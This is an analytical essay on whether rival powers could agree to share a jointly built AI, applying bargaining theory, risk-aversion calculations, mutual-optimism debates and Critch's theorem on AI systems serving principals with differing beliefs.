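Writers on AI have mostly applied the commitment problem to a country that is about to pull ahead. The clearest example is the forum post that applied Fearon's two obstacles to AI. Its author thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that a country which developed superintelligence on its own would gain a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, no other country could then hold it to its earlier treaties. Its rivals might therefore have a self-interested reason to attack before that happened. The author also finds this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

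The author stresses that the rivals would object to how the leading country might use superintelligence, not to superintelligence itself. If that country could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave others alone, they would much prefer this to risking a nuclear war. The proposed remedies therefore try to make such promises believable. One is lie detection good enough to show that leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign. Another is an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others.

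This argument is strongest when everyone can see who is ahead. A race that either side might win is closer to Bas and Coe's situation before anyone has the new technology, when balanced odds keep the peace. If China's leaders do think they can catch up, as McGuire suggests, they have less reason to act against the American lead now than if they thought the race was lost. But a decisive advantage in AI might last much longer than the advantage muskets gave. A leader that nobody could ever catch would not need to attack to protect its lead, so there might be less danger of a later war. The loser, however, would have to live permanently with whatever peace the winner chose to offer, which is what Fearon's declining state fears.

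A joint project also gives the declining side an easier way to resist the shift. In a race, B would have to use force or sabotage to stop A from rising. If A needs B's engineers or data to build the shared AI, B can slow A's rise by refusing to take part. A visible shift might therefore lead to a failed negotiation more often than to a war.

Shared ignorance also protects an agreement less when leaving is easy. In the two-period example with even odds, each principal gains 0.4 by waiting, exactly what it would lose by breaking the agreement now. If leaving caused no loss, each would expect 2 whether it stayed or left and, as in Forethought's calculation, only a dislike of risk would give it a reason to stay.

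## Does shared ignorance of who will gain make agreement easier to reach?

Shared ignorance may keep two principals, A and B, from leaving an agreement. The argument that it also helps them reach one rests on four assumptions. Neither knows which of them will end up stronger, and both put the same odds on it. Each judges proposed terms by how well it would itself do in the strong position and in the weak one. Each prefers a guaranteed moderate share to a gamble on getting nearly everything or nearly nothing. Both expect the terms to hold after they learn who has gained.

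If all these premises are true, A and B want the same thing from an agreement, which is protection for whichever of them turns out to be weaker. Neither has to be generous to want this. Forethought compares it to insuring a house against lightning, where owner and insurer can both gain from a policy only if they agree to it before lightning strikes. The argument assumes for now that the stronger principal would honour the terms, which is a separate question.

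### Imagined ignorance and real ignorance

The idea is best known from two thought experiments in moral philosophy. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, considers someone who must choose between social arrangements and has an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. He concludes that a rational person would pick the arrangement with the highest average utility, where utility measures how well each person does by their own standards.

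The philosopher John Rawls (1971) imagined a deeper ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the people behind his veil of ignorance know general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own talents, wealth, religion or aims in life. Rawls thought they would use a rule called maximin, choosing the arrangement whose worst position is the least bad, rather than work with averages.

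Suppose one agreement would give the stronger principal a utility of 9 and the weaker 1, while another would give both 4. A party following Harsanyi would choose the first because its average utility is higher (5 rather than 4), while one following Rawls would choose the second because its worst outcome is better (4 rather than 1). Two parties who don't know which of them will be stronger could therefore still disagree about which agreement to sign. Philosophers have not settled which method is right. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that a recent version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption is untenable.

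Both thought experiments are about what impartial people would choose, so they don't predict what A and B will do. Some critics object that Rawls's hypothetical contract can't bind anyone because nobody actually agreed to it. He replied that it is meant to help people work out what they already believe about justice. Real principals also know what they value, unlike Rawls's imaginary parties. The Chinese and American governments may have no idea who would win a race, but each knows which political system it prefers. Not knowing who is stronger might therefore help them divide an AI's benefits without helping them agree on whose wishes the AI should follow.

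In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962, republished by Econlib), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock consider real negotiators choosing rules for their group's later decisions. These people know who they are and what they own, but they can't foresee which side of future disputes they will be on. Each expects to win some votes and lose others, so each wants rules that serve an average member well. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players agreeing on the rules of a game before it starts.

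To gain from a biased rule, a negotiator would have to foresee which issues will come up, predict how a neutral rule would settle them, dislike some results, and know of another rule that would do better on those issues. Buchanan and Tullock accept that this may often be possible. But the negotiator would also have to be confident that the biased rule would not do more harm on other issues, and everyone else would have to accept it. They assume that the choice of rules itself has to be unanimous, so a rule that plainly favours one member would fail.

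This argument depends on a long series of decisions over which wins and losses roughly even out. But A and B may face something closer to a single draw, in which AI permanently strengthens one of them. The loser could not expect to win next time, so the only reason for either to agree beforehand would be to insure against losing.

The argument also fails if everyone can already see who will usually win. Buchanan and Tullock say it has little relevance to a society split into distinct groups, one of which has a clear advantage when the constitution is written. In the AI version of Intelsat, for example, the other founders would know from the start that the United States could win any ordinary vote. Even where nobody has such an advantage, ignorance may not be enough for everyone to agree. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a column on a later book by Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan, says that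 uncertainty about the effects of rules greatly widens the scope for agreement, but the column leaves open whether agreement would be unanimous.

### What the insurance is worth

Forethought's calculation for the United States and China gave a surplus of 9,800 units when each had an even chance of winning. It works for other odds too. Let A win with probability p. In logarithms to base 10, the winner's 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and the loser's single unit has a utility of 0. A can therefore expect a utility of 4p from racing, and its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units. B's is 10^(4(1 − p)). Subtracting both from the 10,000 units gives the surplus:

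S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an equal split unless one side's chance of winning exceeded about 92 per cent. Even with a 90 per cent chance of winning, A would rather have a guaranteed 5,000 units than risk ending up with 1 unit.

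Any surplus leaves room for a deal if neither side has private information, so a larger one doesn't automatically make a deal more likely. In practice, though, the principals have to pay for negotiations and inspections out of the surplus, and one with private information may hold out for more than its true position justifies. A surplus of 9,800 units leaves much more room for these costs and demands than a surplus of 879. But it also gives A and B more to argue about, since at even odds each would accept any share from 1 to 99 per cent. The calculation doesn't determine where in that range they would settle, although an equal split is the obvious choice if their positions are identical.

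The same reasoning applies when the principals don't know whom the shared AI will strengthen. In the two-period example where the shift could favour either side, the principal it favoured ended up with 3.5 and the other with 0.5. With logarithmic utility, before the shift each would value this gamble about as much as a guaranteed 1.3. A binding agreement that gave each 2 would be much better for both.

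### Why waiting shrinks the surplus

Forethought also argues that A and B should sign as early as they can. If both expected A's chance of winning to be higher next year, they would already have raised their estimate today. The odds will move as news comes in, but the average of their possible future values must equal their present value, which makes them what mathematicians call a martingale.

The surplus behaves differently, because it falls faster when the odds become more uneven than it rises when they become more even by the same amount. In mathematical terms, it is a concave function of p. Its second derivative is

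S″(p) = −16(ln 10)²(10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))),

which is negative for every p. A result called Jensen's inequality then guarantees that the average future surplus is no larger than the present one, whatever the odds are now.

Suppose A's chance is 0.8 today and is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9 next year. The surplus today is 8,409 units. Next year it will be 9,353 if A's chance falls to 0.7 and 6,016 if it rises to 0.9, for an average of 7,685.

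A might still want to wait. If the two always divide the surplus equally, signing now gives A 5,789 units, while waiting gives it either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values at 6,091. B gets 4,211 by signing now but values waiting at only 3,759. B can therefore offer A an extra 400 units to sign now, and both will prefer that to waiting. Forethought makes the same point more generally: the side that is behind has more reason to hurry and can compensate the leader for not delaying.

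These figures also show that a short delay does less harm than the fall in the surplus suggests. The average surplus falls by 724 units, but A and B will still have 10,000 units to divide next year. They lose only certainty about how they will divide them, which is worth about 150 units to them together. Waiting until one of them has won is the greater danger, because the winner then has nothing left to insure against.

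### Principals who don't want insurance

The size of the surplus depends heavily on how much the principals dislike risk. If they dislike it less, as with the square-root utility that Forethought uses in another example, the surplus at even odds falls from 9,800 units to about 4,900. If both are risk-neutral, meaning they value every unit equally, the surplus disappears and only the cost of racing gives them a reason to agree. For them, shared ignorance is no better than shared knowledge, because uneven odds did not narrow the bargaining range in the earlier example of a race, and the single offer never failed when both principals knew whom the technology favoured.

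Shared uncertainty can make a deal possible even if only one party dislikes risk. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the pie is large and 10 if it is small, with even odds. Annie is risk-neutral and values this prospect at 55 units. Bob has logarithmic utility and values it at about 32. If Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units when the pie is large, in return for 8 from her when it is small, the prospect becomes worth 66 units to her and about 35 to him. A government that feared ending up with nothing could make a similar deal with a partner more willing to take risks.

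Risk-neutral parties can also gain from ignorance if they care about different outcomes. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben each have 50 units whatever happens. Ava thinks resources would do a hundred times more good if a certain moral theory proved correct, which has a 10 per cent chance. Ben values resources equally either way. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if the theory is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. This nearly doubles the good she expects to do and leaves him slightly better off. Two principals might trade influence over a shared AI in the same way, each getting more say in the circumstances it cares about most. But Ava can't do much better than double her expected impact, however much she cares about one outcome, because Ben has only 50 units to trade.

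Some principals might prefer the gamble. A movement that believed its aims required control of nearly everything would see little value in a guaranteed half, and no fixed division could satisfy two such movements.

### What the parties already know

Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, but real principals usually know something about their prospects. Forethought's shorter article, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, says that deals made in ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. In the article's model, this is fully true only when the odds are even. If A has an 80 per cent chance of winning and splits the surplus equally with its rival, A gets 58 per cent of the pie. With a 99 per cent chance, A gets 96 per cent. Risk aversion reduces A's advantage considerably when the race is fairly close, but hardly at all when A is almost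 certain to win.

In John Locke's social contract, people know their own sex, wealth and social class when they agree to form a government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, women, and men without enough property, could rationally give up equal political rights because they would still gain from living in a political society. An agreement can therefore make everyone better off and still be very unequal. Rawls used the veil of ignorance to rule out such bargains.

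A small country or company joining a shared AI project might be in a similar position. It may not know exactly how AI will change the world, but it knows that it has few chips and little prospect of winning a race, and its partners know this too. In Forethought's model, such a party would give up its tiny chance of winning for almost nothing, so there would be room for an agreement, but the model doesn't guarantee generous terms.

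### Signing before they understand

Forethought's shorter article suggests that the start of an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) "may be the last period of shared ignorance" about some lasting outcomes. This gives the principals a reason to agree quickly, but it is also when they least understand what they are signing.

Forethought worries that a principal will later realise that its reasoning was poor even given what it knew at the time. It is not worried about the ordinary regret of someone who buys insurance, never claims on it, and might wish they had kept the money. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers representing a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich.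 A government could make a similar mistake about resources whose uses nobody has yet discovered, especially if it relied on AI advice that its leaders did not fully understand.

The essay suggests several safeguards. Society might require parties to show that they understand a deal before they enter it. An impartial body, perhaps with help from AI, could cancel deals that were clearly misjudged at the time. Society could also limit how much of their future resources parties may commit and what the recipients may do with them. According to the essay, none of these safeguards would be fully reliable, and they might block some good deals.

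Some of the safeguards would suit individuals better than states. Nobody can make the United States or China pass a test before signing a treaty. A right to cancel misjudged agreements would also give the stronger principal an obvious excuse to back out as soon as its obligations came due. An expiry date would limit the harm from a mistake, but Forethought warns that both sides might then race to be in the strongest position when the agreement came up for renewal.

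A cap on the commitment looks more promising. Suppose each principal commits only a tenth of whatever it ends up with, the essay's example figure for individuals. At even odds, the winner of Forethought's race would keep about 9,000 units and the loser would get about 1,000. With logarithmic utility, each would value this deal at about 3,000 units, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an equal split. A small commitment could therefore provide more than half of the insurance of an equal split, and the principals could decide what to do with the rest when they knew more.

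### When ignorance blocks a good agreement

In Forethought's model, refusing to sign is an enormous gamble, so not knowing who will gain encourages agreement. The same ignorance can discourage agreement if staying out is safe and signing is the gamble.

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, asked why governments so often fail to adopt policies that would make their countries richer. In a simple example, 100 people vote on a reform. Forty of them know that they will each gain 0.2. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 0.2 and 40 will lose 0.2, but nobody knows which. The reform would produce a net gain of 4, and it would pass by 60 votes to 40 if everyone knew how they would fare. But each of the 60 uncertain voters has a two-thirds chance of losing and so expects to lose about 0.067. They all vote no, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40.

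This happens even if nobody minds risk and everyone knows that most people would support the reform once it was in place. Fernandez and Rodrik think it may help explain how Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opened up to trade. In each case, an authoritarian government imposed the reform against the wishes of business, which later became the reform's staunchest defender. Before the reform, it was hard to predict which firms would do well.

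Ignorance can also help to pass a reform that most people will regret. Suppose 10 voters are sure to gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects a small gain on average, so everyone votes yes. Once the 70 losers find out who they are, they can vote to reverse the reform. If voters reject a reform, they never learn who would have gained, so they have no reason to change their minds. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this uncertainty favours the status quo. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a published comment with the same title as their paper, argues that reforms may last longer than they suggest, because people move into the activities that a reform rewards and then vote to keep it.

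The same difficulty can arise between two principals, even though they don't decide by majority vote. Suppose A is sure to gain 0.2 from a shared AI, while B has a one-third chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-thirds chance of losing 0.2. Together they can expect to gain about 0.13, but B will refuse because it expects to lose about 0.07. If both could find out beforehand how B would fare, B would sign in a third of cases. The problem could also arise within a principal, such as a government that needs the support of industries and agencies that each fear they would lose, even if the country as a whole is likely to gain.

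Risk aversion makes this obstacle worse, whereas in Forethought's model it creates the reason to agree. Fernandez and Rodrik note that risk-averse people may resist a large reform more firmly because it increases the uncertainty they face. The effect depends on whether sharing an AI looks riskier than continuing the race. Two powers in a close race might see a shared AI as the safer option, while a country that felt secure and did not expect the race to affect it much might see the same project as an unnecessary risk.

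Compensation can remove the block. A could pay B 0.1 to take part, and both would then expect to gain. In the vote, the 40 sure winners could each pay 0.12 into a fund, which would give each of the other 60 voters 0.08. Everyone would then expect to gain. If the uncertain voters disliked risk, a better plan would be to wait for the results and have each of the 60 winners pay 0.16 into a fund for the losers. All 100 people would then be guaranteed a gain of 0.04.

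Requiring unanimity without compensation would only make the reform harder to pass, since a single voter could stop it. But if compensation is possible and enforceable, any reform with a net gain can be made attractive to everyone. Those who stand to gain most have to offer the others enough to win their votes, whereas under majority rule 60 people expecting small losses can defeat 40 who are sure of larger gains. Unanimity also helps protect the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that the majority may want to break its promise to compensate the losers once it knows who they are. It can't do this by a vote if any change to the payments needs the losers' consent, although a principal strong enough to ignore the rules might stop paying anyway.

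The drawback of unanimity is that each party can threaten to withhold its consent until it gets most of the benefit. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that rational people would always want unanimity if reaching decisions took almost no time or effort. In large groups, however, they think bargaining could take so much of both that agreement would be almost impossible. A and B already need each other's consent to build a shared AI, so a unanimity rule adds little difficulty for them. In a coalition of thirty countries, any one could hold up the project, even if it had little to contribute.

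## What happens when each party expects to be the one that gains?

Shared ignorance requires A and B to put the same odds on who will come out ahead. Suppose instead that each gives itself a 0.8 chance of winning a race for the whole pie and expects to lose 0.1 of the pie by racing. Each then expects 0.7 without a deal and won't sign for less. Their demands add up to 1.4 pies, so no fixed split of one pie will satisfy both. At least one of them must be overestimating its chances, and racing would still waste 0.2 of the pie.

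Political scientists call it mutual optimism when each party expects to be the one that gains. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made the idea famous as a cause of war, and *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) describes it as one of the most widely accepted explanations. It can prevent agreement even if neither side is sure of winning. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by racing. No fixed split can satisfy both if the chances they give themselves add up to more than 1.2. For example, if A gives itself a 0.5 chance and B gives itself a 0.75 chance, A will demand at least 0.4 and B at least 0.65, for a total of 1.05.

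Principals that dislike risk can still reach agreement when both are much more optimistic. In Forethought's calculation, a power that gave itself a 0.8 chance of winning would accept about 1,600 of the 10,000 units, so an equal split would easily satisfy two such powers. No fixed split would satisfy them if each put its own chance above about 92 per cent. Mutual optimism is therefore most dangerous to agreement between principals that don't mind risk or are almost certain of victory.

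### Learning from the other side's confidence

Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), objected that rational parties should learn from each other's willingness to fight. If B is ready for a war, B has probably seen encouraging evidence about its chances, so A should become less confident about its own.

They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats three of the six numbers Bob could roll. But Bob would reason the same way and play only with a 4 or higher, so her 4 can at best tie. Once both rule out playing with a 4, a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only 6s, which always tie and still incur the fee, so nobody plays.

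Their theorem extends this reasoning to war. It assumes that war is costly, that it begins only if both sides stand firm, and that both know when it is about to begin. It also assumes a common prior, so the two sides would give the same odds if neither had secret evidence. Averaged over all the situations in which war would break out, each side's chance of winning would have to exceed its share of a settlement by at least its cost of fighting. But the two chances add up to 1, and so do the two shares, so this is impossible if fighting costs anything.

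The theorem still holds under some kinds of poor reasoning, such as ignoring unpleasant news. As Fey and Ramsay acknowledge, it can fail if the two sides start from different enough priors, because then no single set of odds applies to both.

Slantchev and Tarar replied that the theorem gives each side too much power to prevent a war. In one of their examples, each side has an even chance of winning and would lose a quarter of the pie by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The only available settlement gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. B would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's assumptions A can stop the war by choosing to negotiate. Neither side is uncertain about anything in this example, so the peace can't depend on what they learn from each other.

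Slantchev and Tarar argue that optimism causes war by leading parties to take risks. In the earlier one-offer example, A offered only 0.2 because the technology might not favour B, and a favoured B refused. Fey and Ramsay would object that A is no longer optimistic once B has refused, and would raise its offer if it could telephone B before the fighting began. Slantchev and Tarar show that A can remain optimistic after a refusal if B has more than two possible strengths. If B's chance of winning might be 25, 50 or 75 per cent, A may learn from a refusal only that the chance isn't 25 per cent. A may then make a slightly better offer that the strongest B would still refuse. Optimistic parties can also end up at war unintentionally while trying to prove how strong they are.

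Fey and Ramsay (2011) argue in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

Slantchev and Tarar's assumptions seem to fit a shared AI better. A principal can race without anyone's consent, and its rival can't force it into a joint project. The principal's refusal to sign might also be a bluff.

But this debate is mainly about optimism that comes from private information. If A and B have read the same reports and reached different conclusions, B's confidence gives A no new facts. A might lower its estimate of its odds out of respect for B's judgement, but it might also conclude that B is wrong. Inspections wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because neither principal is hiding anything.

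### Turning the disagreement into a bet

Terms that depend on what happens can still satisfy both principals. Suppose they agree that whoever proves right will get 0.9 of the pie and the other will get 0.1. Each thinks it has a 0.8 chance of being right, so each values the contract at

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

This is better than the 0.7 each expects from racing, so both would sign. The contract is better than racing only if the larger share is more than about 0.83.

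The two valuations add up to 1.48, which is more than the total to be divided, so the principals can't both be right about what they will get. But the contract leaves them better off on average. An outsider who thought the race was even would value racing at 0.4 to each principal and the contract at 0.5, because the contract gives both of them much the same gamble as the race without the waste.

Principals who dislike risk would make a smaller bet. If we take logarithmic utility and a total of 10,000 units from Forethought's calculation, the best contract that treats both alike gives 8,000 units to whoever proves right and 2,000 to the other. Each would value this contract about as much as a guaranteed 6,100 units, compared with 5,000 for an equal split. They would want insurance if neither knew which was stronger, but when each is confident of its own strength, both prefer terms that favour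 whoever turns out to be stronger.

The contract only works if A and B can observe the disputed event without fighting. They can't observe who would have won a race they never ran, so they need a substitute event to bet on. Suppose A thinks the best models will continue to require the newest chips, while B thinks older chips will soon be enough. They could bet on whether a model trained on older chips passes an agreed set of tests by a certain date.

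Each party must be almost as confident of winning the substitute bet as it is of winning the race. If each gave itself only a 0.7 chance of winning the bet, even a winner-takes-all contract would be worth no more than racing. The bet must also be hard to rig, since A could try to stop B from getting older chips, or B could train a model specifically to pass the tests. And the loser must honor the contract, which it may no longer want to do once it knows the result.

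Conditional terms also do little to correct optimism based on secret evidence. Fey and Ramsay's theorem is related to a result in economics that two rational people who share a prior can't have common knowledge that both expect to gain from trading a risky asset. Slantchev and Tarar don't think this result is much help in understanding war, but they accept it for trade, where either side can decline. Either side can also decline a bet, so if B were unusually eager to bet on older chips, A should wonder whether B already had a model that could pass the tests.

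### Critch's theorem

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that bets of this kind arise even if nobody writes them into the contract. In his model, two players build a machine to act for both of them. Before it starts, they choose its policy, which specifies what it will do after every possible sequence of observations. The players may want different things and have different beliefs about how the world works. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other, with each player judging by their own beliefs.

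If the players have the same beliefs, a theorem of Harsanyi's applies. The machine should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. If their beliefs differ, Critch proves that at each step a Pareto-optimal machine must choose the action that maximises

wA × PA × EA + wB × PB × EB.

Here wA and wB are the weights at the start. PA is the probability A's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given the actions it took. EA is the utility A would expect from the action, according to A's own beliefs. PB and EB are the same quantities for B. The ratio of the machine's current weights is therefore wA × PA to wB × PB, so the weights shift towards whichever player better predicted what the machine observed.

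To prove this, Critch imagines a coin toss between two worlds, one where A's beliefs are true and only A's utility counts, and one where the same holds for B. A policy is Pareto optimal if, for some weighting of the coin, it would be the best policy for a single agent that didn't know which world it was in. Such an agent would revise its odds after every observation by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and those odds are the weights on A's and B's utilities.

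Suppose the weights start equal, and A gives an event a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.2. If the event happens, the weights become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If a second event to which they assign the same probabilities also happens, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. Smaller disagreements shift the weights more slowly.

| Events in a row that A thought more likely than B did | A's weight if A said 0.8 and B said 0.2 | A's weight if A said 0.6 and B said 0.4 |
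|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.88 |

A can gain most of the weight without predicting every event correctly. If A gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 0.6, B gives each 0.4, and 60 of them happen, A's weight ends up about 3,300 times as large as B's. A system that made many observations could therefore come to serve one principal almost exclusively, even if the principals disagreed only slightly about each one.

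How the principals' weights translate into shares of the benefits depends on their attitudes to risk. With logarithmic utility, each principal's share of a divisible pie equals its weight, which is why the best bet in the earlier example was 8,000 units to 2,000. If both are risk-neutral, the one with the larger weight gets everything.

Critch's example falls between these cases. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour, but each expects a utility of 27 if the whole cake goes to whoever predicts it correctly, compared with 20 from an equal split. No machine with fixed weights can do as well for both. If they were only 60 per cent sure, each would expect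 only 18 from the bet, and they would do better to split the cake.

### What the theorem assumes

Critch assumes that each player knows what the other believes and does not want to revise its own beliefs further. Fey and Ramsay's theorem does not cover this case, in which the players still disagree although neither has anything left to learn from the other. If Bob had seen evidence that Alice hadn't, she would want to learn from it first, and Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange for it.

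The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A machine that served A alone would be Pareto optimal, but B would never agree to build it. The players still have to bargain over the weights, and each has reason to exaggerate what it could get without a deal. Critch warns that they may also misreport their beliefs, and leaves designing a system that rewards honesty to future work.

Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behavior in a simple environment (*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, 2018). Two governments would have the much harder task of stating their beliefs about everything a powerful AI might observe. They would probably have to limit the rule to a short list of events, which would also make its effects easier to foresee.

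### An agreement that shifts power

Contracts like this are easy to sign because both principals expect to benefit. In the example with odds of 0.8 and 0.2, each expects its own weight to rise from 0.5 to 0.68 on average after the first event. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, hope such terms will make countries more willing to share an AI than to race for one. They argue that contracts between parties with different beliefs will tend to contain implicit bets anyway, and that making the bets explicit might help negotiations succeed. But they add that the principals must still be willing to uphold the contract once the bets have been settled.

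The proviso matters because the contract itself shifts power when A and B have different beliefs. The AI's weights then move even if neither principal has become stronger, whereas with identical beliefs they stay fixed whatever happens to the principals' strength outside the agreement. After two events, B could go from an equal say over the AI to almost none. B would have given this only a 4 per cent chance if the events were independent, so it might suspect A of rigging them before it accepted that it had been wrong.

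How much B would want to leave depends partly on what the events were. If they had nothing to do with strength, B might still have an even chance in a race and could expect 0.4 of the pie, far more than a weight of 0.06 is likely to bring. If they showed that A would probably win a race, B's prospects outside the agreement would have fallen along with its weight. Bets on who will be stronger may therefore be safer than bets on unrelated matters. But the theorem applies to both kinds of bet, and a fully Pareto-optimal AI would respond to any observation that its principals had predicted differently. Critch and Russell also do not model what principals might do to the system after building it, which they describe as a separate technical challenge.

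A and B could limit the shift by capping their bets. If both have logarithmic utility and each gives itself a 0.8 chance of winning, a contract that gave the winner 7,000 units and the loser 3,000 would be worth about 5,900 units to each. That is only slightly less than the roughly 6,100 from the best possible bet, and it would leave the loser with 50% more than that bet would.

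## Does the agreement survive once it is known who has gained?

A principal can have good reason to sign an agreement and, later, equally good reason to leave it. When principal A signs, the alternative to its agreed share is a gamble that it might lose, but if A then pulls ahead, the alternative becomes a prize that it will probably win.

In Forethought's race for 10,000 units, both principals prefer an equal split to racing as long as p, A's chance of winning, is between about 7.5 and 92.5 per cent. Above that range, A prefers to race, because its expected utility from racing, 4p, is more than the roughly 3.7 it gets from 5,000 units.

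That leaves a wide margin on the day they sign. But if nobody can enforce the agreement and the odds keep moving afterwards as they would in a race, the equal split will eventually fail, whatever the starting odds. A race ends with a winner, so A's chance has to finish close to 0 or 1, and it must cross one of the limits on the way. If the split fails before the principals have divided anything, they have gained nothing by signing, because they still face the original gamble.

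### Does a joint project stop the odds from moving?

In a joint project, nobody is racing, so it may never become known who would have won. The agreement depends instead on who would win if it collapsed at a given moment. If A and B have the same model and similar computing power, their odds of winning could change little for years.

These odds can also change predictably, unlike those in Forethought's argument for signing early. There, p was the probability of a single event, so news could move it but nobody could expect it to rise. A collapse next year and a collapse in ten years are different events, and the odds can differ between them in ways that both principals foresee. The principals can therefore also plan to keep the odds steady. Forethought suggests that they grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small violations before these add up. This works only if each can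 observe the other's capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Each might even leave the other a way to disable its systems, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. However, Forethought worries that a principal could secretly build up the technology it needed to break away.

A joint project also gradually reveals whom the shared AI strengthens, but unlike a race, it doesn't have to end with a winner. On Forethought's assumptions, the equal split survives if the stronger principal ends up with a 75 per cent chance of winning after a collapse of the agreement, but not if the AI gives one principal a decisive advantage.

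### How large a shift can a fixed split survive?

Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, studies this question for a government and a rebel group. The government proposes a split of the country's resources. A random shock then makes the rebels stronger or weaker, and both sides see the result. Either side can then accept the split or start a war, which leaves the winner with only a fraction α of the resources. Both sides are risk-neutral, so each fights if α times its chance of winning is more than its share.

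Suppose A and B start out equally strong, and the shock could favour either by the same amount. Let q be the highest chance of winning that either could end up with. Either side could then expect αq from fighting, so a split that is safe against every shock must give each side at least αq. The pie has size 1, so such a split exists only if 2αq is at most 1, which means q is at most 1/(2α).

If a war would destroy a fifth of the pie, α is 0.8 and the limit is 62.5 per cent. Taylor's formula gives the same limit as the size of the shock rather than as a chance of winning. With α at 0.8, the largest shock that a safe split can survive turns even odds into odds of 5 to 3. If a war would destroy only a tenth, the limit falls to about 56 per cent. An equal split is always safe if a war would destroy at least half.

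When the two sides start out unequal, a safe split exists as long as A's and B's highest possible chances add up to no more than 1/α. With α at 0.8, A's chance can therefore vary by up to 25 percentage points, whether from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent or from 65 to 90. Taylor finds that unequal sides can withstand larger shocks to their armaments. This is because the same shock changes the odds less when one side is already well ahead.

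The proposer might not offer a safe split even if there is one. Suppose A, the proposer, starts with an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the shock could leave it with a chance anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent. A could guarantee peace by offering B 0.267 of the pie. But if shocks of every size are equally likely, as Taylor assumes, A gains about 0.003 of the pie on average by offering 0.235 instead and accepting a 13 per cent risk of war, while B loses about 0.03.

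Taylor's limit is much lower than 92.5 per cent mainly because the two sides are risk-neutral. If they had logarithmic utility, and a war left the winner with 8,000 of the 10,000 units and the loser with 1, each would keep to an equal split until its chance of winning passed about 95 per cent. Two risk-neutral powers in Forethought's race, where fighting destroys nothing, would abandon an equal split as soon as either was ahead. Leaders who dislike risk can therefore keep to an agreement despite large changes in strength, but only if they still dislike risk when they are winning.

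Taylor's model also does not allow renegotiation. If A's chance rises to 80 per cent with α at 0.8, A can expect 0.64 from fighting and B can expect 0.16. Any split that gave A between 0.64 and 0.84 would leave both better off than fighting, but they fight because the only split available gives A half. Taylor has in mind conflicts in which talks are hard to arrange, such as the Nigerian Civil War, which went on for three years without a ceasefire despite international efforts. Partners in an AI project would presumably meet regularly, so they should find it easier to agree on new terms.

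### What renegotiation can save

If A's chance of winning Forethought's race rises to 95 per cent, A needs about 6,310 units to stay in the agreement. That leaves up to 3,690 for B, who values racing at only about 1.6. B should therefore accept a smaller share, even if it seems unfair. Some split suits both principals unless the leader is certain to win.

Renegotiation avoids the waste of a breakdown, but it may not preserve the insurance that A and B wanted when they signed. The table below shows how much of that insurance survives, assuming that A and B were equally likely to take the lead, that the odds then settle at the level shown, and that the one behind gives up only what it has to.

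| Leader's chance of winning once the odds settle | Leader's share | Other principal's share | Value of the agreement to each at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 3,690 | 4,800 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 880 | 2,800 |
| 0.999 | 9,908 | 92 | 950 |

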